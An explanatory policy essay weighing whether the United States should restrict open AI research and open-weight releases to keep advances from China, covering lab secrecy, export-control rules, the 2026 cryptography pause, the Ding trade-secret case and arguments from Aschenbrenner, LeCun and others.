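# Should the United States restrict open AI research to keep advances from China?

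## What could be closed, and what already has been

American companies and universities have published much of the research behind modern artificial intelligence, and researchers in China and elsewhere read it. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made the best-known case for keeping such discoveries secret in his essay series *Situational Awareness* (2024). The best-known opponent is Yann LeCun, a Turing Award winner and Meta's longtime chief AI scientist, who argues that the United States leads in large part because of open work.

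The two camps often misunderstand each other because "open" has several meanings. A paper is open if anyone can read it. A model is open if anyone can download it, even if nobody outside the company knows how it was made. A laboratory is open if it hires from any country.

Frontier labs are the companies that train the most capable models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. A trained model is a file of numbers called model weights, and anyone who has the file can run the model. Anyone may download the weights of an open-weight model, but its maker may still keep the data and the training method private. Models therefore vary in how open they are. In *Open-Source AI & Open Models Reading List*, Lambert (2026) recommends to newcomers Irene Solaiman's argument that licences, running costs and access to data all affect how open a model is.

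Compute efficiency is how much capability a developer gets from a given amount of compute, the processing power used in training. An algorithmic secret is an unpublished method or know-how that makes systems better or cheaper to train. (RAND, a policy research institute, prefers "algorithmic insight".) Rivals can also copy some of a model's abilities by distillation, which means training their own model on its outputs. Restricting publication would not prevent this, because distillation requires only access to the product.

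### Five measures

Proposals to close AI research come down to five measures, listed here from mildest to strongest.

1. Guarding what labs already keep secret. A lab tightens its computer security, lets fewer employees see the weights and the training methods, and checks the backgrounds of those who do. Scientists elsewhere lose nothing they had before.
2. Labs choosing to publish less. A company delays a paper, strips out the training details or never writes the work up. No law is necessary.
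3. Barring people or institutions by nationality or sanctions status. An employer keeps Chinese citizens off a project, or a conference turns away a university on a US sanctions list. In 2019 the IEEE, a large engineering society, stopped employees of the Chinese company Huawei from reviewing papers for its journals, then reversed itself within days.
4. Government review or licensing of research before publication. Officials read the work first and can delay it or block it.
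5. Restricting open-weight releases. The government forbids developers to post the weights of some class of models, which takes a working product away from American universities and firms as well as from foreign ones.

The ranking is rough, since a ban on releasing the weights of one dangerous model could do less harm to science than a broad bar on Chinese students. It also matters who acts. Labs can guard their secrets and publish less without anyone's permission, and over the past decade they have come to publish much less.

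### How the labs closed

In 2017 eight researchers at Google published *Attention Is All You Need*, which introduced the Transformer, the neural-network design behind almost every large language model since. A competent reader could rebuild the design from the paper. OpenAI used it for its GPT models (the T stands for Transformer). Google had given a future competitor the main component of its models, which partly explains what Google did later.

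OpenAI made the first well-known retreat from open release in February 2019. It had trained GPT-2, a text generator, and feared that people would use it to mass-produce spam and fake news, so it released a small version first, then larger ones in stages, and the full model only in November. But it published the paper at the start, with most of the method in it, and that August two recent Brown University graduates rebuilt the largest version with about $50,000 worth of compute. OpenAI was withholding the model's weights while publishing the research, and its decision was about misuse by anyone and had little to do with China.

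By March 2023, anyone could pay to use GPT-4, but OpenAI's technical report on the model left out its architecture, size, hardware, training compute, data and training method. OpenAI cited the "competitive landscape" and safety. Ilya Sutskever, then the company's chief scientist, told The Verge that competition was the more important reason at that point, but that safety would become more important over time.

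Google DeepMind later restricted publication too. The Financial Times reported in April 2025 that the lab was imposing a six-month delay on generative AI papers it considered strategic, and that researchers had to convince several colleagues before publishing. One researcher could not imagine Google releasing the Transformer paper today. Current and former staff told the newspaper that the company was protecting its products from rivals.

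Meta kept releasing open models the longest. It let the public download its Llama models, and in July 2024 its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, published an essay in favour of open release. A year later he wrote that Meta would have to be careful about what it opened, citing safety. According to Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026), a newsletter from a group that tracks trends in AI, Meta reportedly discussed abandoning Llama 4 Behemoth, a planned open-weight model, in favour of a closed one. By April 2026, press reports said its next model, code-named Avocado, would also be closed, though Meta apparently still planned to offer open versions "eventually".

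Some companies have become more open with their models and others less. Epoch AI also notes that Alibaba has moved toward closed releases, while Baidu dropped its commitment to closed models, citing the success of DeepSeek, a Chinese rival that releases its models' weights. The NTIA, an agency of the US Commerce Department, observed in its report on open weights that Meta, Google, Microsoft and others had released models for download, but not always their most advanced ones.

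The labs have closed their research mostly for commercial reasons. OpenAI and Meta also cited safety, and may have been sincere, but neither said it was becoming less open mainly to keep discoveries from China. The commercial motive appeared again in October 2026, when the labs were negotiating with outside evaluators, the firms that test models for dangerous behaviour. Stan (2026), citing Reuters, reported in *AI labs sought control over what outside evaluators publish, Reuters says* that Anthropic and OpenAI had sought strict control over what evaluators could publish because they feared that trade secrets would reach rivals. Anthropic replied that evaluators it had worked with before choose for themselves what to publish. OpenAI said that it removes secret details but does not want to approve whole reports.

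When a company keeps research secret to stay ahead of its competitors, it also keeps some of that research from China, but only as a side effect. It loses as much from a reader in California as from one in Beijing. The commercial motive also determines what stays hidden and for how long. A six-month delay can be enough, and the company may publish a method with military uses if the method has no bearing on its products.

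In late 2026 the frontier labs still publish a good deal, just very little about how they train their best models.

| Lab | What it still makes public | What it keeps back |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Safety research, test results for new models, and the weights of gpt-oss, a pair of smaller models from 2025 | Weights and training methods of its leading GPT models |
| Anthropic | Safety research, test results for new models, and some mathematics, including recent papers on lattice cryptography | Weights and training methods of Claude |
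| Google DeepMind | Scientific papers, safety research, and the weights of its smaller Gemma models | Weights and training methods of Gemini |
| Meta | Research papers and the weights of its older Llama models | Behemoth, which it never released |

Readers who want a complete training recipe have to look elsewhere, for instance to Olmo, a series of models from the nonprofit Allen Institute for AI, which Lambert lists as fully open. A new legal limit on publication would therefore remove fairly little of what the frontier labs publish about training. It would most affect universities, nonprofits and the smaller developers that still explain how their models work.

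### What the law protects

American policy presumes that science is open. The Reagan administration set out that presumption in September 1985 in the *National Policy on the Transfer of Scientific, Technical and Engineering Information*, better known as National Security Decision Directive 189. Intelligence studies had found that universities and federal laboratories were a small but significant part of what Soviet-bloc spies were after. But in 1982 a National Academy of Sciences panel led by Dale Corson had concluded that, although a lot of American technology had reached the Soviet Union, open scientific communication was a minor route.

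The directive defines fundamental research as basic and applied research whose results scientists ordinarily publish and share widely. The definition excludes proprietary research, industrial development, design and production. The products of fundamental research are to remain unrestricted "to the maximum extent possible". Where national security requires control, the government must control the work by classifying it, and an agency has to decide whether to classify before it awards the grant. The agency may not restrict how researchers carry out or report unclassified work, except where a statute provides otherwise.

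Scientists had fought for the directive and mostly liked it. *Ensuring that fundamental research remains unrestricted*, in *Physics Today*, described it as a milestone. *Continuing debate over science and secrecy*, in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, argued that a careful reading of the text and its cover memorandum revealed a loophole for further controls. Later administrations reaffirmed the policy, but because it is still a presidential directive, a president can withdraw it.

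The directive also leaves a gap on AI, because it covers federally funded work at colleges, universities and laboratories, and the frontier labs pay for their own research. A parallel provision in the export control rules, the fundamental research exemption, does apply to them. Research meant for open publication is generally free of export controls, whoever funds it, and so is material that is already public. The exemption lapses when researchers accept limits on publication for proprietary or security reasons. The odd result is that the government could control the export of a method a lab keeps secret, but the lab can usually avoid those controls by publishing it.

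Export controls also apply inside the United States. If a company in California shows controlled technology to an employee who is a Chinese citizen without US permanent residency, the law treats this as a "deemed export" to China, and the company may need a licence. The rule covers only technology on the government's control list, and AI controls have centred on chips, so it has done little to keep Chinese researchers away from model training. The Commerce Department could apply the rule to certain unpublished training methods by adding them to the list, without new legislation, and labs would then have to sort their staff by citizenship.

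### The AI Diffusion Rule

The government came closest to controlling the models themselves in January 2025, in the last days of the Biden administration, when the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which runs export controls, issued what the industry calls the AI Diffusion Rule. Most of the rule concerned chips, but it also contained the first export controls on AI models, according to *The Parting Blow*, a briefing by the law firm ArentFox Schiff. In the preamble to the rule, published as *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), BIS argued that more capable models would help hostile actors build chemical and biological weapons, mount cyberattacks and carry out mass surveillance.

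The control covered the weights of closed models, meaning those whose developers have not published the weights, trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations. That is about five times the compute that outside analysts estimate for GPT-4. Sending these weights abroad required a licence, except for companies headquartered in listed allied countries that stored them securely and outside China and other countries under US arms embargoes. BIS (2025) also applied the control to weights that foreign developers produced outside the United States in data centres running on controlled US chips, and to altered versions of those weights. It warned cloud companies that they might be abetting an illegal export if they helped a customer from outside the allied group train a model above the compute threshold.

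The rule exempted open weights. In *Ensuring U.S. Security and Economic Strength in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2025), the White House assured developers that the rule did not inhibit the publication of these weights "in any way". The exemption rested partly on law, since export controls generally don't cover published information, and partly on a judgment about benefits and risks. The NTIA had advised the government to monitor open models, gather evidence, and keep the option of restricting some future class of weights if the risks came to outweigh the benefits.

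Under the rule, a lab would have needed a licence to send its weights to one company in India, but not to post them online for anyone to download, including people in China. No lab was likely to give away its best product just to avoid applying for a licence. The rule relied on labs' commercial self-interest to keep the most valuable weights closed, and controlled where those weights could be sent.

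Nobody ever had to comply with the AI diffusion rule. The compliance deadline for most of it was 15 May 2025, and that week the Trump administration announced that it would rescind the rule. BIS told its enforcement officials not to apply it and promised a replacement, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion as Biden Exits* (2025). Later controls have so far not covered open weights. The trade news site Forkast reported that the federal process for reviewing frontier models in 2026 does not cover them, although the administration has signalled that this could change. Lambert argued in July 2026 that such vague oversight could soon lead to a ban on the strongest open models.

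### The cryptography pause of 2026

The government has already gone beyond guarding secrets in one field, cryptography. The National Security Agency (NSA), which breaks codes for US intelligence, asked for a halt to AI-powered research in the field, and Google, OpenAI and Anthropic all paused, according to two anonymous sources in a Reuters story that ran as Geo News' *US NSA weighing restrictions on AI-powered cryptography work* (2026). Anthropic's work had been on hold since October, and Google's had stopped in November. In *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI*, written for Axios, VandeHei (2026) separately reported the request but was less sure that every lab had complied. VandeHei wrote that intelligence officials feared, among other things, that China could steal the work and use it to break encryption.

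While testing unreleased models, researchers at Anthropic and OpenAI found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. In a joint statement on 5 December, the companies acknowledged the findings, said they had consulted the government on what to disclose and when, and declined to publish their methods or the exact dates of discovery (Anthropic and OpenAI, 2026). They also stressed that the newer encryption standards, designed to withstand quantum computers, do not share the flaws. Unlike in the GPT-4 report, the reason for withholding details here is plainly security.

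Beyond a pause, the NSA is considering draft rules that would require security clearances for sensitive cryptography work in the AI industry and give the agency a first look at significant findings, which is a form of government review. Clearances normally go only to US citizens, so the requirement would sort researchers by nationality, and one of the Reuters sources said some foreign cryptographers could lose access to their own work. Reuters could not establish whether the rules would be formal requirements or who would enforce them.

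If they do become binding, they would be the strictest US limits on cryptographic technology since the 1990s, when the government tried and failed to control the export of encryption software. In 1999 a federal appeals panel held that requiring a license to export encryption source code was an unconstitutional restraint on speech. The court withdrew the opinion to rehear the case, but the government loosened its rules before the rehearing.

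Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, accepts that the government should decide who sees such work and when. Christopher Soghoian, an independent security expert, told Reuters that the effort would fail because foreign AI companies would do the research themselves. Anthropic and OpenAI made a similar point while withholding their own methods, citing the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser's warning that slowing legitimate research will not stop adversaries from making the same discoveries. One of the Reuters sources said that Anthropic had lost nearly two months of work, and that some estimates place Chinese models only 90 days behind American ones.

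## The case for locking research down

Aschenbrenner worked at OpenAI on controlling AI systems smarter than people, until the company fired him in April 2024. He says a major reason was a memo he sent to the board about weak security, but OpenAI denies this. That June he published *Situational Awareness*, and many hawks still start their arguments from its chapter on security.

He estimates that better algorithms raise compute efficiency by about half an order of magnitude a year, so each year a lab needs roughly a third as much compute to get the same result. This gave no country an advantage while labs published their methods, because anyone with enough chips could catch up. The leading labs have since stopped publishing, and their improvements now accumulate in private. Two years of private improvements are equivalent to ten times more compute, and four years to a hundred times more,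 which is why he claims that a defended lead could be worth 10 to 100 times more compute. He guesses that US export controls on chips raise Chinese labs' computing costs about threefold, so a lab that leaks all its improvements gives away an advantage of about that size every year.

Aschenbrenner also expected labs to need new training methods because they were running short of fresh text. He thought the next methods, perhaps reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) or synthetic data, would matter as much as the invention of large language models. He predicted that these breakthroughs would leak to the Chinese Communist Party within 12 to 24 months, a period that ended in June 2026. No theft of this kind has been publicly proven, but that is weak evidence either way because successful spying usually stays secret.

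He mostly recommends the mildest of the five measures, guarding what labs already keep secret. He thinks only a few dozen people at a lab need the full details of a given breakthrough, so the lab can vet and monitor them and keep each group's work separate from the others'. He points to quantitative trading firms, which protect methods that an employee could explain to a competitor in an hour. He thinks companies will also need the government's help against a determined Chinese effort, because it can vet staff more deeply and threaten leakers with prison. He does not ask for limits on university research. He writes that nearly all the important algorithmic progress now happens inside the labs and that academia is "surprisingly irrelevant", so his argument does not support closing conferences or screening professors' papers.

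### What security costs

Aschenbrenner accepts that security slows research. A single lab may refuse a 10% slowdown while its competitors run at full speed, but he argues that the country is better off if every lab accepts one. Suppose American labs working at full speed build a two-year lead of one order of magnitude, or a factor of 10. Working at 90% speed would reduce that lead to 0.9 of an order of magnitude, or a factor of about 8, while leaking every discovery would eliminate it.

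That comparison makes the choice look easy because it sets perfect security against total leakage. Let *s* be the speed of research under tight security as a fraction of its current speed, *l* the share of discoveries that reach China anyway, and *L* the share that would reach it without the extra security. Tight security increases the lead only if *s* × (1 − *l*) is greater than 1 − *L*. Suppose half of all discoveries leak today, which leaves a two-year lead worth a factor of 3.2. If security halves the leakage and research runs at 90% speed, the lead rises to 4.7. If the same security cuts research to 60% speed, the lead falls to 2.8, which is smaller than it would be without the extra security.

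Methods that Chinese researchers discover independently count as leaks in this calculation, and restrictions can't prevent those discoveries. So the argument depends on how well labs can keep secrets and how much secrecy slows their own research.

### The Ding case and other thefts

The best-documented theft from an American AI company is Linwei Ding's theft from Google. Ding, a Chinese citizen, joined the company as a software engineer in 2019. In 2022 and 2023, he copied more than two thousand pages of trade secrets to a personal account while arranging a job at one Chinese start-up and then founding another, according to the US Department of Justice's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage*. The pages described Google's own AI chips, its networking hardware, and the software that joins thousands of chips into one supercomputer. This technology for training models is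 valuable, but it is neither a set of model weights nor the sort of training breakthrough Aschenbrenner had in mind.

Google almost missed most of Ding's uploads. According to The Wire China's account of the trial, the company noticed a smaller batch in early December 2023 and questioned Ding by video while he was in China. He signed a statement that he had deleted any confidential files, and the investigator closed the case. Google reopened it later that month only because somebody outside the company reported that Ding had pitched his start-up to investors in Beijing. Google staff then searched the logs and found the rest of the uploads.

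In January 2026 a jury convicted Ding on seven counts of trade secret theft and seven of economic espionage, a crime that requires intending to benefit a foreign government or knowing that the theft will do so. In August the judge threw out all seven espionage counts for lack of evidence of that intent or knowledge, but let the theft counts stand (Reuters, *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned*, 2026). In his ruling he called the theft "ad hoc, disorganized and feeble" (Law360, *Ex-Google Engineer Wins Partial Acquittal After IP Theft Trial*). Ding was sentenced in September to one day less than a year in prison (Miller, *Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets*, 2026). The government has since sanctioned five Chinese entities tied to him (Hess, *US sanctions five Chinese entities over trade secret theft*, 2026).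 Ding is appealing his conviction (MLex, *Former Google engineer Ding’s company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*).

The case supports Aschenbrenner's argument about lab security. He thinks Google probably has the best security of any AI lab, yet a mid-level engineer evaded it for more than a year without help from a spy agency. The case provides much less evidence about what China gained. Prosecutors argued that the files would let Ding skip large parts of the design work, but they offered no evidence that he had passed them to anyone. According to Bloomberg Government's *Google AI Espionage Trial Ends With Focus on Engineer’s Intent* (2026), his lawyers replied that more than 160,000 Google employees could open many of the documents. If so, Google was doing little to keep them secret.

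Stricter publishing rules would not have stopped Ding, because Google had never published the documents. The deemed export rule might not have stopped him either, since by 2020 he was close to permanent residency, which would have exempted him.

OpenAI has had two known security incidents. The New York Times reported in July 2024 that a hacker had got into the company's internal messaging system in early 2023 and taken details of its technology from employees' discussions. Executives believed the hacker was a private individual with no link to a foreign government, and they did not tell the FBI. In October 2026, federal agents arrested an OpenAI engineer, a Saudi national, over a hidden audio recorder, according to the US Department of Justice's *Saudi National Arrested for Installing Surreptitious Audio Recording Device at OpenAI* (2026). ABC News' *Employee arrested after listening device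 found in OpenAI conference room* (2026) reported officials' claim that the recorder was meant to capture sensitive conversations about the company's technology. The engineer has been charged but not convicted, and the announcement of the arrest mentioned no link to China.

### How well know-how can be guarded

Marc Andreessen, an investor who favours open models, has said he assumes the labs are so badly guarded that China downloads their research every night. Aschenbrenner quotes him in support. But if Andreessen is right, holding back papers would not keep the research from China.

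*Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), which RAND published in July, is the most careful study of what it would take to guard AI research. It builds on an earlier RAND report, *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), which set out five security levels, each matched to a class of attacker, from amateurs to the top-priority operations of the most capable states. The earlier report concluded that no lab could yet reach the fifth level, and that getting there would require help from the national security agencies.

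Know-how is harder to guard than model weights. The weights are one very large file, which a lab can keep on a few well-defended servers. A training method exists in code, documents, messages and the heads of everyone who works with it, and it can be very short. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues found no strong link between an idea's value and how easy it is to defend, citing the Transformer's central mechanism, which someone could give away in a casual conversation. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, made the same point in March 2025 when he spoke of $100 million secrets that amount to a few lines of code.

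Like Aschenbrenner, they propose dividing up the knowledge so that few people have all of it. They are less optimistic than he is that the groups can be kept small, because many techniques are useless until a large number of engineers can apply them.

| RAND's level | What a lab does | How feasible it is |
|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | Follows ordinary good practice and gives access only to those who need it | Light burden; many frontier labs may do this already |
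| 3 | Classifies its information formally, watches for insider threats, separates its networks and checks its suppliers | More work, but probably possible in a recognisable company |
| 4 and 5 | Moves work into isolated facilities, vets staff to government standards, and restricts travel, remote work and communication | Changes how the lab operates; may take years and government help |

Level 3 is meant to stop insiders and organised criminals, so it is roughly the level at which Google should have caught Ding. Stopping a capable state takes level 4 or 5, and Aschenbrenner's 10% looks optimistic for those levels. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues do not estimate the slowdown, but they expect protecting know-how to hurt productivity more than protecting weights, because the restrictions affect everybody's daily work. They based their ratings on 20 experts' judgments, not on tests of real defences,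 and they take no position on which discoveries a lab should keep secret.

Stolen model weights work immediately, while a stolen method helps only those with the chips, data and engineers to use it. But they can reuse the method in every later model.

### Allies with other priorities

Anthropic's policy paper *2028*, published in May 2026, is as hawkish as Aschenbrenner about the Chinese Communist Party, but it proposes different barriers. It recommends tighter controls on chips, action against distillation, and exports of American AI, but it does not ask for limits on papers. The company argues that algorithmic advances are "both a function and a multiplier of compute". Labs find better methods by running many experiments, which require chips, so a country short of chips will also discover less. Anthropic thinks the United States and its allies could secure a lead of 12 to 24 months by closing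 the loopholes on chips and distillation.

This does not refute Aschenbrenner, because if algorithms multiply compute, a stolen algorithm multiplies whatever compute the thief has. But it makes export controls on chips a higher priority, since they limit both what China can discover and what it can do with what it steals. They also place almost no burden on American scientists. Anthropic does have a commercial interest here, because the distillers are copying its products.

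OpenAI has been similarly hawkish but has not asked for secrecy. In its March 2025 proposals for the White House's AI Action Plan, it called DeepSeek state-controlled and urged the government to use export policy to promote American AI abroad. It also argued that American labs would lose the race if copyright law kept them from training on material that Chinese labs use freely. Anthropic notes that OpenAI has condemned distillation as well. In August 2025, OpenAI released the gpt-oss weights, partly so that developers around the world would build on American models.

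Eric Schmidt, Google's former chief executive and one of the most prominent China hawks in technology, has moved furthest towards openness. He chaired the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, which told Congress in its final report in 2021 that the United States had to win the competition with China. The commission wanted tighter controls on chipmaking equipment, better protection against research theft and easier immigration for skilled scientists. After DeepSeek's success in January 2025, Schmidt wrote in The Washington Post that America needed more open-source AI and that leading labs should be encouraged to share their training methods. He has since warned that governments without much money will standardise on Chinese models, because the best of these are free to download while the best American models are closed.

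Some members of Congress want to go well beyond Aschenbrenner and cut off joint research. Senator Josh Hawley's Decoupling America's Artificial Intelligence Capabilities from China Act, introduced in January 2025, would ban AI imports from China and AI exports to it, and would forbid Americans from doing AI research with Chinese institutions. Critics thought the export ban was broad enough to cover posting an open-weight model. The bill went to committee and does not appear to have moved since.

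John Moolenaar, who chairs the House committee on competition with China, came closer to changing the law with the SAFE Research Act. It would deny federal science funding to researchers who had worked with people affiliated with hostile foreign institutions in the previous five years, including by co-authoring papers or supervising students. The House put it into its annual defence bill in 2025, but universities objected, and negotiators dropped it from the final text that December. Bills on chips and distillation have met less opposition. According to Anthropic, a House committee unanimously approved legislation against distillation, and the full House voted 369 to 22 in January 2026 to stop Chinese firms renting controlled chips in foreign data centres, though the Senate had not passed the chip bill by May.

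### The atomic precedent

Aschenbrenner's main historical example is the atomic bomb. In 1940 Enrico Fermi measured how graphite absorbs neutrons and found that it could sustain a chain reaction. The physicist Leo Szilard begged him not to publish, and Fermi objected angrily but eventually agreed. Early in 1941 the German physicist Walther Bothe made the same measurement, got it wrong, and concluded that graphite would not work. According to this account, Germany had no published American result to correct his error, so it turned to heavy water, which was scarce, and never built a working reactor.

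Historians doubt that the secret mattered so much. Mark Walker's *German National Socialism and the Quest for Nuclear Power* (1989) showed that another German physicist, Wilhelm Hanle, worked out that impurities had spoiled the result and told the army's weapons office. Its officials decided that purifying graphite would cost too much when they could get heavy water from occupied Norway. In 1942 the army concluded that no bomb would be ready in time to affect the war, and it never gave the work nearly as many resources as the United States gave its own project.

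A defender of secrecy can answer that Fermi's figures might have changed the officials' minds about the cost, and that withholding them sacrificed little. A stronger example comes from spring 1939, when Frédéric Joliot-Curie's team in Paris refused Szilard's request for secrecy and published its finding that fission releases extra neutrons. Within weeks, German physicists, including Hanle, were writing to their government about uranium.

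But secrecy can also alert a rival. In 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flerov noticed that papers on fission had vanished from Western journals, guessed why, and wrote to Stalin. Klaus Fuchs, a physicist at Los Alamos, then passed the bomb's design to Moscow despite the Manhattan Project's security. The nuclear record suggests that secrecy works best early, before a rival knows that the subject is worth pursuing, and Chinese labs have known for years that AI is.

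### Whether secrecy feeds the race

Many AI safety writers share Aschenbrenner's fear of superintelligence but think his programme increases the danger. Max Tegmark, a physicist who leads the Future of Life Institute, argued in 2024 that trying to beat China to superintelligence is a suicide race, because nobody knows how to control it. In *The Manhattan Trap* (2025), Corin Katzke and Gideon Futerman argued that the race is self-defeating. If superintelligence would bring decisive military power, China has strong reason to match or sabotage an American project, and a government in a hurry is more likely to lose control of what it builds. Schmidt, Dan Hendrycks and Alexandr Wang gave a related warning about sabotage in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025).

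Aschenbrenner answers that a lead gives American labs time for safety. They could pause for months at the most dangerous stage if they were one or two years ahead, but not if they were only one or two months ahead. Anthropic agrees that a close race discourages caution and adds that Beijing will negotiate more seriously with a country well ahead of it. Both arguments depend on the leader using its lead to be cautious, which Aschenbrenner's plan does not require.

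The two sides disagree most about how China would react. Aschenbrenner himself calls it a "saving grace" that the Chinese leadership has not yet made AI its first priority in espionage, and a loud American campaign to restrict research could help change that. The objection that restrictions would provoke China is therefore strongest against a government crash programme or a public ban on Chinese researchers. It has little force against a lab quietly protecting its own weights. Most of these critics also want labs to do that, because a thief who has the weights can remove the lab's safeguards.

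## The case for keeping research open

Few defenders of openness mind if a lab guards its own weights, but they oppose a wider closing of American AI for three reasons. First, open papers and code speed up research everywhere, and the United States gains most because it has the most compute. Second, if American companies keep their model weights closed, the rest of the world will build on Chinese models. Third, the best scientists want to work where they can publish, so limits on papers would make them harder to hire.

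### Speed

LeCun makes the argument about speed most fully in *Learning Abstractions* (2026), a conversation with James Manyika, a Google executive. He says scientists publish so that others can challenge, test and improve on their ideas. Without that check, he says, they fool themselves, and he has seen ideas rise through company hierarchies and look amazing because nobody tried to verify them. He adds that publishing code and sharing tools such as PyTorch let researchers start from each other's work. In a January 2026 interview with The New York Times (also published in DT Next as *An AI pioneer warns the tech ‘herd’ is marching into a dead end*), he called the retreat from openness "a disaster" and warned that American companies could lose their lead to Chinese rivals that still share their work.

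None of this favours the United States so far, because Chinese researchers read the same papers. The usual answer is that the country with the most chips gains the most from any published method. Epoch AI estimated in 2025 that the United States had about 75% of the computing power in the AI supercomputers it had catalogued, and China 15%, a ratio of five to one. Suppose an American lab publishes a method that doubles everyone's compute efficiency. American labs can then do ten units of work for every two that Chinese labs can do, where before they could do five for every one. The gap grows from four units to eight, but the ratio stays at five to one. If the lab had kept the method secret, the ratio would have risen to ten to one. Aschenbrenner measures the lead as a ratio, so LeCun's argument could persuade him only if secrecy slows American research a great deal.

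A lab can also read everybody else's papers and publish none of its own. The frontier labs now nearly do this with their training methods, and it has not visibly hurt them, but it becomes a problem when every lab does it. Andy Konwinski, a co-founder of the software company Databricks and the AI search company Perplexity, said in November 2025 that doctoral students at Berkeley and Stanford were reading twice as many interesting ideas from Chinese companies as from American ones. He compared the American labs to farmers eating their seed corn and predicted that within about five years the labs would suffer too. Konwinski worries more about papers than about model downloads. He thinks the next idea as important as the Transformer will give an advantage to whichever country has it first, and that open discussion makes such ideas more likely.

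LeCun accepts more limits on openness than his public quarrels suggest. He told Manyika that publication matters most for basic research, that companies need not publish work close to a product, and that a country could set a higher bar for publication on geopolitical grounds if it accepted slower progress. Aschenbrenner would leave universities alone. They disagree mainly about what work remains. LeCun thinks human-level AI still needs conceptual breakthroughs that no small team will make in secret, while Aschenbrenner expects the labs to make the important discoveries themselves. Recent history somewhat favors Aschenbrenner on this point. OpenAI developed its first reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, in secret in 2024, though it drew on many years of published research.

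### Whose models the world builds on

Zuckerberg's July 2024 essay, *Open Source AI Is the Path Forward*, defends releasing model weights. He argued that closing American models would not keep them from China, because a model fits on a thumb drive and most technology companies can't stop a capable spy service from stealing it. He also argued that if models were closed, a few large companies and America's adversaries would have the best ones, while start-ups and universities went without.

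Meta has not followed this advice consistently. Its first Muse Spark model, released in 2026, was closed, according to *Life After Llama*, an article from DeepLearning.AI. That August, the company released Muse Glimmer, a family of open-weight models small enough for a laptop, and Zuckerberg published another essay, *The Future is for Everyone*, which warns against concentrating superintelligence in a few institutions. *Meta launches new open-weight AI models* (Nolan, 2026) notes that Meta returned to openness after its recent models had fallen short of OpenAI's and Anthropic's. In October, Meta posted the weights of a much larger model, described in *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (2026). Two linked desktop computers can run it, though the licence limits commercial use.

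The fear behind these releases has some basis. Researchers at MIT and the model-sharing site Hugging Face found in 2025 that Chinese developers accounted for 17% of open-model downloads over the previous year and American developers for just under 16%. Martin Casado, a partner at the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, estimated that year that about 80% of the start-ups he saw using open models used Chinese ones. But downloads measure popularity among people who want free models, and many customers pay for closed American ones.

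Open weights also help China directly. In 2024 Chinese researchers, some of them at a military academy, described a military intelligence tool they had built on an early Llama model. Meta replied that the model was outdated and that its licence forbade military use, but a licence can do little to prevent such use once the weights are public.

In July 2026, Nvidia, Microsoft and more than 20 other companies signed *Open Weights and American AI Leadership*, an open letter that asked policymakers to avoid "premature restrictions" on open models. By 3 August it had more than 270 signatories, including Google, OpenAI and Andreessen Horowitz. The letter argues that cheap, adaptable models will spread AI through the economy, and that defenders against cyberattacks need models as capable as the attackers'. It also defends distillation as a normal technique, while accepting that some efforts to extract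 value from closed models are unlawful. The letter does not ask companies to publish their training methods, so Google and OpenAI could sign it and still keep theirs secret.

Academics often want more than open weights. James Landay of Stanford HAI, the university's institute for human-centred AI, says there is a wide gap between open weights and open source, because outsiders can't reproduce or properly challenge a model without its training data. The gap hardly matters for winning foreign customers, since a bank in Jakarta, for example, needs a model that works and has no use for the training data.

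The signatories also have money at stake. Forlini (2026), in *Top AI companies say they want Chinese models to stay available*, pointed out that free models create customers for Nvidia's chips and lower costs for companies such as Replit, which builds its products on other firms' models. Andreessen Horowitz invests in start-ups that benefit in the same way, and LeCun's new company, AMI Labs, has adopted open source too. Anthropic, which sells closed models, did not sign, but its chief executive, Dario Amodei, called a ban on open models protectionist and ineffective. However, he disputed the letter's claim that wide access necessarily helps defenders more than attackers, and thought the opposite at least as likely. Yoav Artzi, a computer scientist at Cornell, notes in *Open models, narrow interests, hard questions* that somebody has to pay for training, and that if the claims about distillation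 are true, the open models depend on training that the closed labs paid for.

Marc Andreessen, the firm's co-founder, wants more openness even though he assumes that China already has the labs' research. These views are consistent if nobody can fix the labs' security, because secrecy would then keep the research only from Americans, which is also Zuckerberg's point about thumb drives. Aschenbrenner agrees that the labs' security is bad but concludes that they should fix it. He and Andreessen therefore disagree about whether it can be fixed, and Andreessen offers no evidence for his assumption that it can't. Even if China does steal the research, secrecy could still limit its spread there. A spy service may share a stolen method with only a few favoured companies, while publication gives it to every engineer in China, with an explanation.

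### How far Washington agreed

In July 2024, the National Telecommunications and Information Administration reported to President Biden on whether to restrict open model weights. It assessed their marginal risk, meaning the harm they make possible beyond what people can already do with closed models, search engines and other technology. It found too little evidence either to justify restrictions or to rule them out permanently, so it advised monitoring, with thresholds set in advance for when to act. The report did not cover scientific papers.

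The Trump administration was more supportive of open models. Its AI Action Plan of July 2025 said that they could become global standards in business and research and therefore had geostrategic value. The plan left developers to decide whether to release their models openly, but promised them a supportive environment, including better access to compute for academics and start-ups. David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser and one of the plan's three signatories, had written in April that America needed to win in open source to win the AI race. The plan also told defence and intelligence agencies to help labs protect their discoveries from hackers and insiders, so it evidently treated giving away some models as compatible with guarding the best methods.

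That consensus weakened in July 2026, when the Chinese company Moonshot AI released Kimi K3, a free model that rivalled the best American ones. The administration was reportedly considering a ban on Chinese open models, according to Forlini. Public debate has often conflated such a ban with limits on American releases, which would instead keep American weights out of China. Zuckerberg opposed restrictions on foreign models and asked for fewer obstacles to American ones, such as limits on training data. Policy on American weights still matches the NTIA's advice, as the government monitors them but has not restricted their release.

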